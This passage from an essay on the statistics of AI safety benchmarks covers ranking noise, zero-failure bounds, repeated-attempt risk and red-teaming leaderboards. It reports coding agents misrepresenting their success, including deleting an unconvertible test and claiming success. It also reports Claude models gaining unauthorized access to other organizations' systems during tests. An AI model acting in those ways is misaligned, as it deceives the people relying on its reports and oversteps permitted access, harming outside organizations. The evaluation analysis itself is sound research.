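The third table comes from Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which uses five evaluations to give 56 models a Safety Index. The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the index left out harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

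Sampling error alone makes a strict ranking of 56 models doubtful. On a scale from 0 to 100, models with adjacent ranks can be at most 1.8 points apart on average. One of the five evaluations is a version of *FORTRESS*, a test by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues with 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public. A refusal rate of 90% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 1.3 points. If two models' results on individual prompts are correlated at 0.5, the gap between them on this evaluation has to exceed 2.6 points to be statistically significant.

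Combining five evaluations reduces the error. But even if the standard error of the gap between two models fell to 1 point, the gap would have to exceed 2 points to be distinguishable from noise, and that is more than the average distance between neighbors. The fifth evaluation tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. If it presents one request under several tricks, the results will be correlated, much like those from Arena's repeated runs.

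The single number also doesn't show how a model fails. Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones counts for the rest. A model that refuses 97% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 88, and so does a model with 88% on both. The second model lets through 12% of harmful requests, four times as many as the first. A hospital that runs a public chatbot and a laboratory that needs answers about dangerous chemicals would probably choose different models, and an error bar on the 88 would not help either of them decide.

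Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. This makes sense for judging what a determined criminal could do, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without a classifier. It is less informative for a company that plans to run an open model behind one.

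### No failures in a thousand runs

As models improve, more of them will pass every run of a test. That doesn't mean that they never fail. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A model with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect result.

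| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 125 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,675 | 0.08% |

(This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at about 3.7/n.)

This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If a model refused all of Arena's requests in all 3,675 runs, the limit of 0.08% would be too optimistic. In the worst case, the five runs of each request always agree, so there are effectively 735 observations and the limit is 0.4%.

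Ranking models with rare failures takes far more runs than showing that their failures are rare. Suppose one model fails in 0.1% of runs and another in 0.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the formula used earlier for pass rates gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998)/0.001² ≈ 23,500

runs of each model. By then the first model will have failed about 23 times and the second about 47 times. With only 1,000 runs each, the expected numbers of failures are one and two. The worse model would then finish with fewer failures about 18% of the time, and the two would tie another 21% of the time.

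Public hacking competitions can collect enough chats to compare models that rarely fail. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which covers models from 2025 and earlier, ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first with extended thinking and second without it. Attackers succeeded in 1,636 of 112,513 chats with thinking (1.45%) and 1,942 of 120,639 without it (1.61%). The gap of 0.16 percentage points is 3.1 standard errors if the chats are independent.

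The chats probably aren't independent, because one skilled attacker can use the same trick in hundreds of them. Gray Swan's newer tracker lists 4,508 attackers and 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. The thinking version's lead would stop being statistically significant if clustering multiplied the variance by about 2.4, and even a small correlation between one attacker's chats would be enough to do that.

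Judge errors matter more when failures are rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs as cheating, a model that never cheated would score 1%, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%. The same error rate would barely change Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8%. The best models have so few flagged runs that a publisher could have people read them all. That would catch the false alarms, but not the failures the judge missed.

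### When one failure is enough

All three tables rank models mainly by average rates, which can produce a different order from ranking by the chance of at least one failure over several tries. Suppose model A always complies with 5% of dangerous requests and never with the rest, while model B has an independent 4% chance of complying each time it receives any dangerous request. B has the lower average rate. But if each request is tried five times, A complies at least once with 5% of requests and B with about 18.5%.

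The right order depends on who is using the model. A developer whose agent occasionally botches a task is harmed by each failure, so the average rate is the better guide. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask again after every refusal and needs to succeed only once. In Gray Swan's table of safeguards against chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of being broken within one attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one break would be 51%. That figure would be lower if the attempts repeated the same trick, and higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

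*Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on an earlier competition, gives both measures. Attackers caused one policy violation in every 25 chats, yet they broke every agent in the test. When enough people attack for long enough, every model fails at least once, so the at-least-once measure can no longer rank them.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI didn't get reliable help from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For misuse, this measure seems more useful than an average failure rate, because it doesn't depend on how many clumsy attempts the testers include. But the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cover only the attacks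 that FAR.AI tried, so they have the same limits as a run of tests without a failure.

Ordinary users face repeated risks too. Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent severely misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. At that rate, a programmer would have about a 64% chance of at least one such case in 50 sessions, if sessions were independent.

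If every failure costs the same, the model with the lowest failure rate has the lowest expected loss and is the best choice, however high that cost is. Ranking by average failure rate can mislead when some failures cost more than others. Suppose model C fails in 1% of tasks, at a cost of $100 per failure. Model D fails in only 0.2%, but one in ten of its failures costs $100,000 and the rest cost $100. Over 10,000 tasks, C's failures cost about $10,000 and D's about $202,000, although D ranks first by failure rate. A test of 1,000 runs would probably not reveal this difference, because it has an 82% chance of containing none of D's $100,000 failures.

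The most serious failures on record are much rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests run by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found the first three among roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000. A few hundred scenarios built around that situation would be better for comparing models on this risk than millions of ordinary conversations.
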